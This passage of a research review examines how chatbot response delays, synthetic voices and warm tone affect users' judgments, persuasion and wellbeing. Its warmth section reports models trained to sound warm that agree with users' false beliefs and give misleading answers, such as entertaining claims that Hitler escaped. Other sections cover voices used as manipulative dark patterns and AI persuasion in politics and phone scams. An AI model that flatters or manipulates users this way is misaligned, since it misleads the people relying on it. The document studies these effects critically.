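The experiments also differed in whether participants could compare delays. Each participant in the test by Tan and colleagues experienced only one delay, whereas those in virtual reality experienced all three and could easily tell which characters were slow. Someone who had just received an equally good answer in two seconds might be less likely to see a 9-second wait as a sign of thought.

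### Why people may accept a wait but ask less

Slower streamed answers did not clearly lose votes on compar:IA, but they discouraged further questions. On average, doubling the wait for the opening answers lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1%. Most of this drop came from very long waits. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the chance of a second question hardly varied among the fastest 80% of conversations, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest 10%, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the chance was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest 10%.

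The researchers found a similar effect of delay in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Across 4.4 million replies, they again used congestion to separate the effect of delay from that of the question's difficulty. Their estimate implies that lengthening a typical wait from 6 seconds to about 18 would lower the chance that the user sends another message by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39.2%. The evidence was clearest for older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4-class models, the congestion estimate was too imprecise to show whether waiting had any effect.

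A slow reply can discourage a user from asking a second question without changing her vote, so the two measure different things. If a customer asks two chatbots about a refund and both take a minute, the delay gives her no reason to vote for one over the other, but it does give her a reason not to ask again. Even if only one is slow, she may vote based on the answers alone because the wait is over, but she has to consider another wait before asking a second question.

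Tan and colleagues paid participants to finish three tasks, which may be why those who experienced 20-second delays wrote as many prompts as everyone else. Customers are freer to leave, so a company that relied on this experiment and added a pause to make its chatbot seem thoughtful might find that they asked it fewer questions.

Asking another question is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, since people often stop because they have what they need. But congestion should not make an answer more helpful, so people probably ask fewer questions on busy days because they have to wait longer. Instant replays, by contrast, did not clearly change the chance of a second question on compar:IA, even though they lost so many votes.

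### Harsher judgments are not changed opinions

None of these studies measured whether a reply's speed changed users' opinions about its subject. The closest evidence is that compar:IA visitors were more likely to label a replay "incorrect". But the labels were optional, and visitors may have picked one to justify a choice they had already made. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people how likely a specific claim in the answer is to be true before asking for their overall judgment.

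The studies also provide little evidence about emotion. Maslych and colleagues asked participants whether they felt "awkward, scared, and strange", a question that combines several unpleasant feelings but does not measure arousal. Someone waiting for a slow reply might be tense, which is a state of high arousal, or bored, which is a state of low arousal.

The effect of reply speed on persuasion is hard to predict from the votes. People might reject an argument that appears all at once because it seems superficial. Or they might skim it and miss its flaws, much as listeners can find it harder to tell strong arguments from weak ones when someone speaks very fast. An experiment could show people strong or weak arguments for a shop's 30-day refund limit, either streaming or all at once, and measure their opinions of the limit before and after.

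## What does a synthetic voice add to the words it speaks?

A synthetic voice can affect what people choose and how far they trust an answer, but estimates of its influence vary widely. In phone calls with about 4,300 Americans, an AI was about equally persuasive whether it sounded like a man or a woman. In an experiment with 36 young people in China, an authoritative voice made people 21 times as likely to pick a product, but the experiment has serious weaknesses. It is also unclear from comparisons of speech with text whether people find the same words more persuasive when heard than when read.

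### What can change while the words stay the same

A speech system can vary the speed, pitch, loudness and pause length when it reads the shop's refusal notice. It can also change the timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different even at the same pitch and loudness. Many systems now accept a plain instruction such as "sound friendly" instead of a separate setting for each feature. This is convenient, but the designer no longer decides which features change.

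In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had 11 Google voices and 11 OpenAI voices each read a 105-word script ten times "politely and formally" and ten times "casually and informally". The instructions did not mention speed, but every voice was slower on average in the polite readings. The difference was not statistically significant for three of the OpenAI voices. One Google voice averaged 48.4 seconds for the polite readings and 32.7 for the casual ones, or about 130 and 193 words a minute.

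People also tend to slow down when they want to be polite, and the systems probably learned this from recordings of human speech. But Guyer and colleagues found that slow speech can make a speaker sound less confident. A shop that asks only for a more polite voice may therefore get one that sounds less confident when it explains the refund policy.

The 22 voices read from a script, whereas a live voice model composes its reply as it speaks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that a single neural network handles the model's text, audio and images. If a shop tells such a model to sound sympathetic, the model may well add "I'm so sorry" as well as lower its voice. The customer may also answer a gentle voice at greater length than a brisk one, which can make the two conversations differ further.

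An experimenter can avoid the first problem by having a language model write each reply and a separate speech system read it aloud. Avoiding both requires prepared recordings, which rule out a real conversation.

### Male and female callers

Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes an experiment that Ethan Busby and colleagues published in *PNAS*. In May and June 2025, the researchers recruited about 4,300 US adults and asked for their opinions on government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor. Each person then had a live phone conversation with an AI that tried to change their mind about one of the two issues. The researchers randomly assigned the issue and whether the AI's voice sounded male or female.

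The gender of the voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the AI was. The issue and the listener mattered more. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

Much earlier research found that women are less persuasive than men in politics, but it could not easily explain why. Men and women often differ in word choice as well as voice, and even trained actors struggle to suppress such habits in live conversation. Busby and colleagues gave the AI the same instructions for both voices, so any disadvantage for the female voice should have come mainly from how it sounded. The words still varied from call to call, but differences in wording would have hidden an effect of the voice only if they happened to offset it.

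The sample was also large enough to make the lack of a difference informative. If half the participants heard each voice, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. Van Zant and Berger's persuasive readings of a TV review made a larger difference, 0.15, and that was one of the smaller effects in research on human voices.

An earlier summary of the research, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports one exception, that female voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that conflict with gender stereotypes. Calling for higher defence spending might be an example. Male voices were not less persuasive when they went against stereotypes. Dolan's opening summary of the published article does not mention this difference, and attributes gender gaps in influence more to the issue and the listener than to how women sound.

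A penalty for female voices that defy a stereotype could exist without showing up in the overall result. Suppose the penalty is 0.15 standard deviations of persuasive effect and applies in half of the calls with female voices. The average loss is then 0.075, which is slightly too small for the experiment to detect reliably. But dividing 4,300 people by voice, issue and position leaves only about 540 in each group, so the estimate of the penalty is much less precise than the estimate of the overall difference and should be considered tentative.

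The experiment does not show that voices in general make no difference. According to Dolan, two 2015 experiments found that voters tended to prefer candidates with lower-pitched voices, which they associated with strength and competence. But competence is more relevant to choosing a leader than to being persuaded by an argument. Confidence seemed to be what mattered in Van Zant and Berger's experiments, and a male and a female voice can sound equally confident.

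Comparing only one male and one female voice can be misleading, because any two voices differ in many ways besides gender. In Grow Progress's *Case Study*, the company's own test of political advertisements, an advertisement about drug prices raised support for Democrats by 9 points with a male AI voiceover but only 1 point with a female one. With human voiceovers, the woman did slightly better than the man (9 points against 7), so listeners may have disliked that particular female AI voice.

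### An enormous effect in a small experiment

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a company could use a voice as a *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices that serve the company. They recruited 36 people, with an average age of 22.6, through snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. Participants used a website that imitated two Mandarin-speaking assistants, one for shopping and one for answering questions.

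The researchers compared a neutral female voice with moderate and exaggerated versions of voices meant to sound authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain. In some tasks, participants chose among options, including one the researchers wanted them to pick. In others, they rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to buy something or how much they trusted a claim. The shopping information was genuine, but the claims the question-answering assistant promoted were false.

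| Task | Altered voice | Result with neutral voice | Result with altered voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target product | Authoritative (exaggerated) | 2.9% | 61.7% |
| Choosing the target answer | Authoritative (moderate) | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Choosing the target answer | Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Choosing the target answer | Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |
| Willingness to buy | Emotional (moderate) | 3.12 out of 7 | 3.76 |
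| Trust in a false claim | Emotional | 4.97 out of 7 | 5.20 |
| Trust in a false claim | Friendly | 4.91 out of 7 | 4.42 |
| Trust in a false claim | Urgent | 4.78 out of 7 | 3.85 |

Zhang and colleagues report the first result as a 2,027.6% increase. The figure is that large mainly because almost nobody chose the product when the neutral voice described it. The two percentages would fit 1 and 21 people out of 34. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap, but if one more person had chosen the product after hearing the neutral voice, the increase would have been 950%. The difference of 59 percentage points is a more stable measure, and still far larger than the 5-point difference in choice that Van Zant and Berger found.

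The low starting figure of 2.9% is puzzling. An illustration in the paper shows the target product alongside two alternatives, so people picking at random would choose the target about a third of the time. The much lower figure suggests that the product was unattractive or that something else put people off it. The results for the neutral voice also ranged from 22.7% to 34.8% across the three question-answering comparisons, which suggests that the choices depended heavily on the material or on which participants received it.

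The altered voice may also have worked by making one option stand out. If the neutral voice read the alternatives and a different voice read the target, participants could guess that the assistant was recommending the target. This would explain why authoritative and emotional voices had similarly large effects on the choice of answers, even though the researchers designed them to sound quite different. To test whether authority itself matters, an experiment could have one group hear every option in the authoritative voice and another hear them all in the neutral voice. If authority makes any option more appealing, both groups should make about the same choices, and the voice would steer people only when a designer uses it for just one option.

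Zhang and colleagues also made small adjustments to the texts to suit the voices, so the words were not strictly identical. Their measurements of the recordings did not always match the intended designs. They meant the friendly voice to be higher than the authoritative one, but in the moderate versions the friendly voice averaged 225 hertz and the authoritative one 238. The urgent voice was supposed to be fast, yet it produced sounds at a slightly lower rate than the neutral voice. People may have responded to some other feature, such as timbre, so a designer cannot learn from the experiment which feature made a voice effective.

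The ratings are more believable than the choices. All the reported changes in average ratings were smaller than one point, and some would work against a company trying to manipulate its customers. A moderately urgent voice raised willingness to buy from 3.50 to 3.74, but an exaggerated one lowered it to 3.24. One participant said the urgency was motivating until it became too intense and provoked resistance. Others thought a friendly voice was too casual for factual information or sounded like a sales pitch.

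Small changes in attitude can produce large changes in choice when people are nearly indifferent. If most customers think one coffee machine is very slightly better than another, a slight push could make most of them switch. The ratings and choices in this experiment may therefore be consistent, but they came from different tasks, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the voices influenced people without their noticing. But when questioned afterwards, participants identified the type of voice correctly 76% of the time, though they had more trouble telling a moderate version from an exaggerated one. Some who noticed that the voice had changed assumed this was normal for voice shopping or news, so they may have heard the tone clearly without suspecting that it was meant to influence them.

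The experiment makes it plausible that a shop could steer customers by describing one product in a distinctive voice. It is poor evidence of how much an authoritative voice would increase sales, particularly among older customers or in other languages. Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers avoid authoritative voices when users need to make an unbiased choice. Reading every option in the same voice would be a simpler precaution and would also remove any advantage from standing out.

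### Hearing an argument or reading it

In 2024, before GPT-4o's voice mode was widely available, OpenAI tested how persuasive the model's voice was. More than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race either listened to a recorded clip of the AI or a person, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. OpenAI measured changes in which party they said they would hypothetically prefer.

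The AI's clips shifted people's opinions 78% as much as the human clips did, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as the human conversations did. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, almost nothing remained of either effect (−0.72% for the AI's clips and 0.8% for its conversations).

OpenAI classified the model's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as just reaching medium risk. These ratings don't show that text was more persuasive, because the two tests were too different to compare. The text test measured opinions on specific political topics and compared the AI with professional human writers, whom it outperformed in 3 of 12 cases. People may be more willing to reconsider a single policy than to switch their preferred party.

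The results are also out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because language models and synthetic voices have improved since 2024. In recent text experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, AI was more persuasive than expert debaters. Outside testers had also raised a concern with OpenAI that false information might be more persuasive if the model spoke it emotionally or emphatically. The voice test did not settle this, which would require recordings of the same false claim in a flat voice and an emphatic one.

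Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, studied persuasion in both speech and text. GPT-5 tried to change people's minds about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". In the spoken version, a separate system read GPT-5's written replies aloud. Both the 24 people who talked with the AI and the 32 who discussed similar statements in writing changed their beliefs more than a control group, which discussed unrelated topics.

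This shows that AI can persuade through either medium, but not that the two are equally effective. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between speech and text only if it was at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The group sizes also imply that the control group had only nine people. Participants who heard the AI could also read a transcript on the screen, so Moore and colleagues tested speech and text together rather than speech alone.

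*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which surveyed 4,100 US adults using both recordings and transcripts of simulated scam calls. Participants rated some synthetic voices about as well as human ones, or occasionally slightly better. This suggests that the disadvantage OpenAI found in 2024 is not inevitable, although a phone scam is a very different kind of persuasion from a political conversation. The result does not show whether hearing a call has more effect than reading the transcript, because it compares synthetic voices with human ones.

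Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Cheryl Bracken and colleagues in which spoken praise made a computer seem nicer, while written praise made it seem more intelligent. Speech may therefore make a chatbot seem more likeable but less competent than text would. If it needs both qualities to persuade someone, the two effects could partly cancel out.

Comparing speech with text is also difficult because people usually listen more slowly than they read. The unrestricted AI in the experiments with debaters wrote an average of 294 words per message, which would take about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute. Few people would sit through that in a conversation, so a voice assistant has to be briefer. Moore and colleagues limited each audio clip to 30 seconds, enough for about 75 words at that speed.

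The limit matters because the AI in the debating experiments lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short messages. A spoken chatbot might therefore be less persuasive than a written one simply because it conveys less information in the same time. An experiment that gave both chatbots the same words would isolate the effect of hearing them rather than reading them.

### Emotion in the voice and in the listener

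Unlike text, a voice gives listeners something to mimic. When choosing among options, 29 of Zhang and colleagues' 36 participants responded most strongly to passionate voices, which the researchers attribute to emotional contagion. But they measured choices, willingness to buy and trust, not how participants felt. One participant said the emotional voice gave the impression that the speaker "genuinely cared about my understanding", which is a judgment about the speaker's feelings. Another found the emotional tone "a little sarcastic and weird at times".

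Listeners can detect attitudes in a voice without relying on the words. Rabin and colleagues cite research in which people thought a slower message sounded more polite, even in a foreign language. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments in which children could recognise what a robot speaking gibberish was meant to express. These studies separate voice from content more completely than a paraphrase can, but they tested what listeners recognised rather than what they felt.

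The emotional voice's effect also depended on what it was saying. It made people more willing to buy, but when it commented on the credibility of a review in the question-answering task, it lowered their trust from 4.41 to 3.47. A pure contagion effect should not depend so much on the task. This looks more like social appraisal, because participants seem to have considered whether the emotion was appropriate, and several thought it made factual information less objective.

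The gentle and brisk versions of the refund notice use the same words, so comparing them would be a useful test of how a voice affects what customers feel. Customers who hear the gentle version should become calmer if the voice works by contagion, but if they find it patronising, they might become angrier even though they recognise it as gentle.

Enjoyment may also influence how cautious people are. The University of Kansas's *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 people who used assistants such as Siri and Alexa. People who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to see less security risk and be less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities were linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment.

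Andrew Chen, who led the research, thinks that people find it hard to judge the technology behind an assistant, so they rely on how comfortable it makes them feel. His team also found that the more comfortable people became, the more steeply perceived risk fell. OpenAI similarly warned that GPT-4o's humanlike voice could lead people to trust false answers.

However, the survey did not assign people different voices, and it counted appearance and personality as humanlike qualities along with voice. People may describe an assistant as more humanlike because they enjoy it. Someone who has used an assistant for years without trouble also has good reason to see less risk in it, and may enjoy it more.

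## Does training a chatbot to sound warmer change what it says?

Training a language model to sound warmer can change its answers as well as its tone. In the main experiment on this question, warm versions of five models made more factual errors than the originals and agreed with users' false beliefs more often. A later study found that retraining models without changing their tone did about as much harm, which casts doubt on how much of the effect was due to warmth.

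Yazan and colleagues limited changes in content by rewriting prepared answers, but a company can't do this with a chatbot that writes its own replies. To make the chatbot warmer, the company changes its instructions or retrains it. Because the same model produces both the tone and the claims, this may change the claims too. Suppose a customer tells the shop's chatbot that she has had an awful week and thinks she can appeal until 24 March, when the real deadline is 14 March. The original chatbot might correct the date. If the warmer one replies "Yes, you've still got plenty of time!", she may miss the deadline. An experiment that stated the same deadline in both versions could not reveal this risk.

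### How five models became warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models from 2024: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The examples came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, divided evenly among six types, such as factual questions, creative writing and refusals.

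GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies to sound like a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so they may have missed some changes in meaning.

To measure warmth, they used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate whether a reply sounded more like a friend or a stranger. In simplified form, the score for a text $x$ is:

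$$W(x) = \ln P(x \mid \text{"My friend said"}) - \ln P(x \mid \text{"The stranger said"})$$

The score is higher when the words are more likely to come from a friend. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The researchers then asked the original and warm models 500 questions on each of three subjects (general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In some versions of a question, the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the chatbot, or mentioned the stakes. In some, the user said they believed a wrong answer. GPT-4o marked the replies, and the analysis covered 439,792 of them.

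### More errors, and more agreement with false beliefs

Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points. When users expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

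When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. *Sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, may explain part of this gap but not all of it, because the warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), put the gap at 7.60 points when users stated no belief and 10.98 when they stated a false one, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

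News of the study often confused percentages with percentage points. The *Nature* article reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. A press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) changed this to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, 30% more mistakes would bring that to 26%, but a rise of 30 points would bring it to 50%. The article also states that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, and that figure is a relative increase.

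The earlier version's results for each model show that the range of 10 to 30 points describes the worse cases. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Sad, with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
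| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Warmth training reduced the accuracy of both Llama models and Qwen-32B much more when users expressed sadness. On questions where the user stated no false belief, sadness made the loss smaller for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The average effect of sadness therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will behave.

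### When warm wording becomes a different claim

The Oxford Internet Institute published some of the answers. In one pair, the user asks whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and adds that she thinks he did. The original model answers no and explains that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April.

The warm model's reply begins, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together." This is mostly a change of style, although "intriguing" hints at a mystery. The reply then says that many people believe Hitler "did indeed escape", which describes public opinion instead of answering the question about Hitler. It says there is no definitive proof but claims that declassified American documents support the idea. Because the reply leaves out the suicide and offers evidence for the escape, a reader who trusts it will be misinformed about what happened.

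The model could have been warm and still corrected the claim, for example by writing, "It's a fascinating story, but Hitler didn't escape. He killed himself in Berlin on 30 April 1945."

In another pair, the user asks whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, without giving an opinion. The warm model replies that some people believe they were and others have doubts, which is true but doesn't answer the question. This is evasion rather than sycophancy, because the user had stated no false belief for the model to agree with. The Hitler answer may also be evasion, since it appears below a neutral question in the earlier version of the paper.

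### What the controls rule out

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had become less capable in general. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. General damage or weaker safeguards are therefore unlikely to explain the errors in the larger models.

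Length doesn't explain much of the effect either. The warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

For the most informative control, the researchers retrained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to sound cold, using the same conversations but with concise, direct and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If the conversations or the retraining process had caused the warm models' errors, the cold models should have made similar errors.

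However, cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth. Training a model to be direct may encourage it to commit to an answer, which could offset some of the damage from retraining. The comparison shows that warm training is worse for accuracy than cold training, but it doesn't show how retraining would have affected accuracy if the tone had stayed the same.

The last control used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to make three models warmer without retraining them. This sometimes reduced accuracy, but the losses were smaller and less consistent than with retraining. In the earlier version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.1 points but raised Llama-70B's by 4.4. When users stated a false belief, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 9.3 points and Llama-70B's hardly changed.

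### Why warmth might bring agreement with it

Models may learn the connection between warmth and accommodation from human writing. People often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting a friend who is upset. If supportive phrases often appear alongside this behavior, training a model to use more of those phrases may also make it more accommodating.

Another possibility is that warmth training strengthens a habit the model may have learned from preference ratings. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's judgments about which of two replies is better. If raters sometimes prefer a friendly wrong answer to a blunt correct one, a model can learn to put agreement ahead of accuracy. Goals other than tone can also compete with accuracy. Models made less accurate claims when they were instructed to persuade people with facts.

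If either explanation is right, warmth should do the most harm when the truth is unwelcome. The results for false beliefs fit this prediction, and so do the results for sadness in some models. But neither explanation easily accounts for the extra errors on general-knowledge questions, where the correct answer is unlikely to upset anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

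### Is warmth really the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They retrained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with ChatGPT's original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the original replies and then for the warm ones.

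| Model | General knowledge | Common misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2, −6 | −9, −9 | −2, −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −14, −5 | −3, −2 | −10, −9 |

Across these nine comparisons, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between the training and the tests. Training on long, varied conversations prepares a model poorly for short factual questions, so it may get worse at them whatever its tone.

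This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same kind of conversations did so little harm. Differences in method may account for some of the disagreement. The models that Shi and colleagues retrained processed about five times as many conversations in training, at twice the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. This could have damaged the models generally, enough to hide a smaller effect of warmth. Their tests of misconceptions and medicine were also multiple-choice, which leaves a model less room to hedge or humour the user than a written reply does.

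Their sycophancy test can't settle the matter either, because the models had little room to become more sycophantic. Even before retraining, they chose the user's side at least 93% of the time when asked for opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy.

Shi and colleagues then trained the three models on warm replies to a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. The models' scores for general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine changed by no more than 3 points. Training a model to sound warmer therefore does not have to cause large losses in accuracy.

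Warm training lowered the models' scores on a test of honesty, which measured whether they would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user asked for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The researchers also trained versions that were warm only for emotional support, and direct, firm or professional for other subjects. For all three models, these versions were more honest than the always-warm ones, including with the larger set of conversations.

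The test has only 125 questions, so the size of each difference is uncertain. Training a model to be firm when a user is wrong also partly trains it to disagree, which changes what it says as well as its tone. Still, the results suggest that constant warmth has a drawback that a more selective tone can reduce.

### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

A single reply can easily be both warm and accurate, so the problem is getting a model to write such replies reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of adding warmth will reduce accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

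Rewarding empathy without checking the facts seems risky. In a single trial by Shi and colleagues, this kind of training raised a small model's empathy score on mental health questions from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its general-knowledge and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. The reward included another model's rating of whether a reply was accurate, but no comparison with a correct answer.

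Instructions about when to be warm can help, but they are imprecise. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, it answered 62.0% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 73.2% under a plain prompt. Some of that drop may come from strict marking, which could reject correct answers that were worded differently. A prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects raised the score to 74.6%. But it also made replies to mental health questions less empathetic than the plain prompt did (3.35 out of 5 compared with 3.67), apparently because the model overapplied the warning against unnecessary warmth.

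*FIGS* (2026) found a similar difficulty in eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made seven worse at acknowledging users' feelings appropriately. In a smaller test of four models, two had the same problem even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. A brief instruction about either accuracy or tone can change both.

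## Do tone and voice affect users' wellbeing over weeks of use?

Over about a month, a warm or expressive chatbot does not seem to leave the average user less lonely or in better mental health than a cooler one, but it can make people more attached to it. In a trial with about 2,000 British adults, people whose chatbot behaved like a friend were sadder when their conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, although they found the chatbot less engaging.

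### Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice

In the best-known trial of voice and wellbeing, researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied 981 people who used ChatGPT over 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which roughly means use that a person struggles to control.

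In the revised version of their paper, from October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of either the type of voice or the type of conversation. In the first version, from March 2025, they reported that both voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text. This advantage was smaller among people who used the chatbot more each day, especially with the neutral voice.

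The first version already contained reasons for doubt. One analysis accounted for each person answering the same questions repeatedly and found no significant effect of voice. Another lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, although the degrees of freedom should be slightly fewer than the independent observations. Five sets of answers from each of 981 people would make 4,905, so the analysis probably treated each person's weekly answers as if they came from five different people.

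That mistake makes chance differences look like real effects. If each person answers $m$ times and the answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the true margin of error for a comparison between groups is larger than the calculated one by a factor of:

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

People who are lonely one week are usually lonely the next. If each person gives five answers with a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error should be about twice as large as it would be if the answers were independent. A result that seemed to have a 1% probability of arising by chance (*p* = 0.01) would then have a probability of about 21%.

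The revised result does not rule out a small effect of voice. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, a simple comparison of final scores can reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, for example, that is 0.15 points. Adjusting for initial scores would make the comparison more sensitive, but it could still miss a small effect.

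Dropout is a bigger worry, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished. If people who wanted company got bored with the neutral voice and quit, those who stayed in that group may have been less lonely from the start than those who stayed in the engaging-voice group.

Even a clear difference between the voices would have been hard to attribute to sound. The researchers created the voices partly through written instructions about the chatbot's personality, which changed what it said as well as how it spoke. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so if participants had become less lonely over the month, the cause could have been the chatbot or something else, such as having more company as the weather improved.

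### Why heavy users of the neutral voice looked worse

The first version's claim about heavy users depends on how the effect of voice changes with daily use. In a model of this kind, the difference in loneliness between a voice user and a text user who both spend $t$ minutes a day with the chatbot is:

$$D(t) = \beta_{\text{voice}} + \beta_{\text{voice}\times\text{time}}\,t$$

Suppose the first coefficient is −0.10 and the second is 0.01. Someone who barely uses the chatbot is 0.10 points less lonely with a voice than with text. At 10 minutes a day there is no difference, and at 20 minutes the voice user is 0.10 points lonelier than the text user.

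The researchers assigned the voice but let participants decide how long to use it, so heavy users of a flat voice may be different kinds of people from heavy users of another. The study therefore doesn't establish that heavy use of a flat voice makes people lonely, though a person looking for company might well find one frustrating after a while.

Comparing only heavy users can make a chatbot's voice seem to affect loneliness when it doesn't. Suppose one group of 100 people uses a chatbot with an engaging voice and another group of 100 uses one with a neutral voice. Each group has 10 very lonely people (scoring 3.0), 20 fairly lonely people (2.5) and 70 who are not very lonely (2.0), and neither voice changes anyone's loneliness. If both the very lonely and the fairly lonely become heavy users of the engaging voice, but only the very lonely become heavy users of the neutral one, the heavy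 users' average loneliness is about 2.7 with the engaging voice and 3.0 with the neutral voice.

| Average loneliness | Engaging voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| Light users | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Everyone | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The engaging voice helped neither heavy nor light users. It looks better in both groups only because the analysis adjusted for time spent. Comparing everyone assigned to each voice, regardless of how much they used it, avoids this error.

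The same problem affects the finding that remained after the revision. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. The chatbot may have taken up time they would have spent with friends. But lonely people may also turn to a chatbot because their friends are unavailable, and someone who loses a job in the second week may become lonelier and have more time to chat. Measuring loneliness at the start helps account for people who were already lonely, but not for changes during the study, such as losing a job.

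### Making a chatbot behave more like a friend

A later trial had far fewer dropouts and varied the chatbot's manner more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% completed the four weeks. The chatbot used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify.

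The researchers wanted to control how *relationship-seeking* the chatbot was, by which they mean how much it showed personality, humour and apparent emotion, talked about itself, and acted as if it cared about the user. They first collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. From these, they calculated a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the difference inside the model. They then added a multiple of the vector to the model's internal activity as it processed a conversation:

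$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

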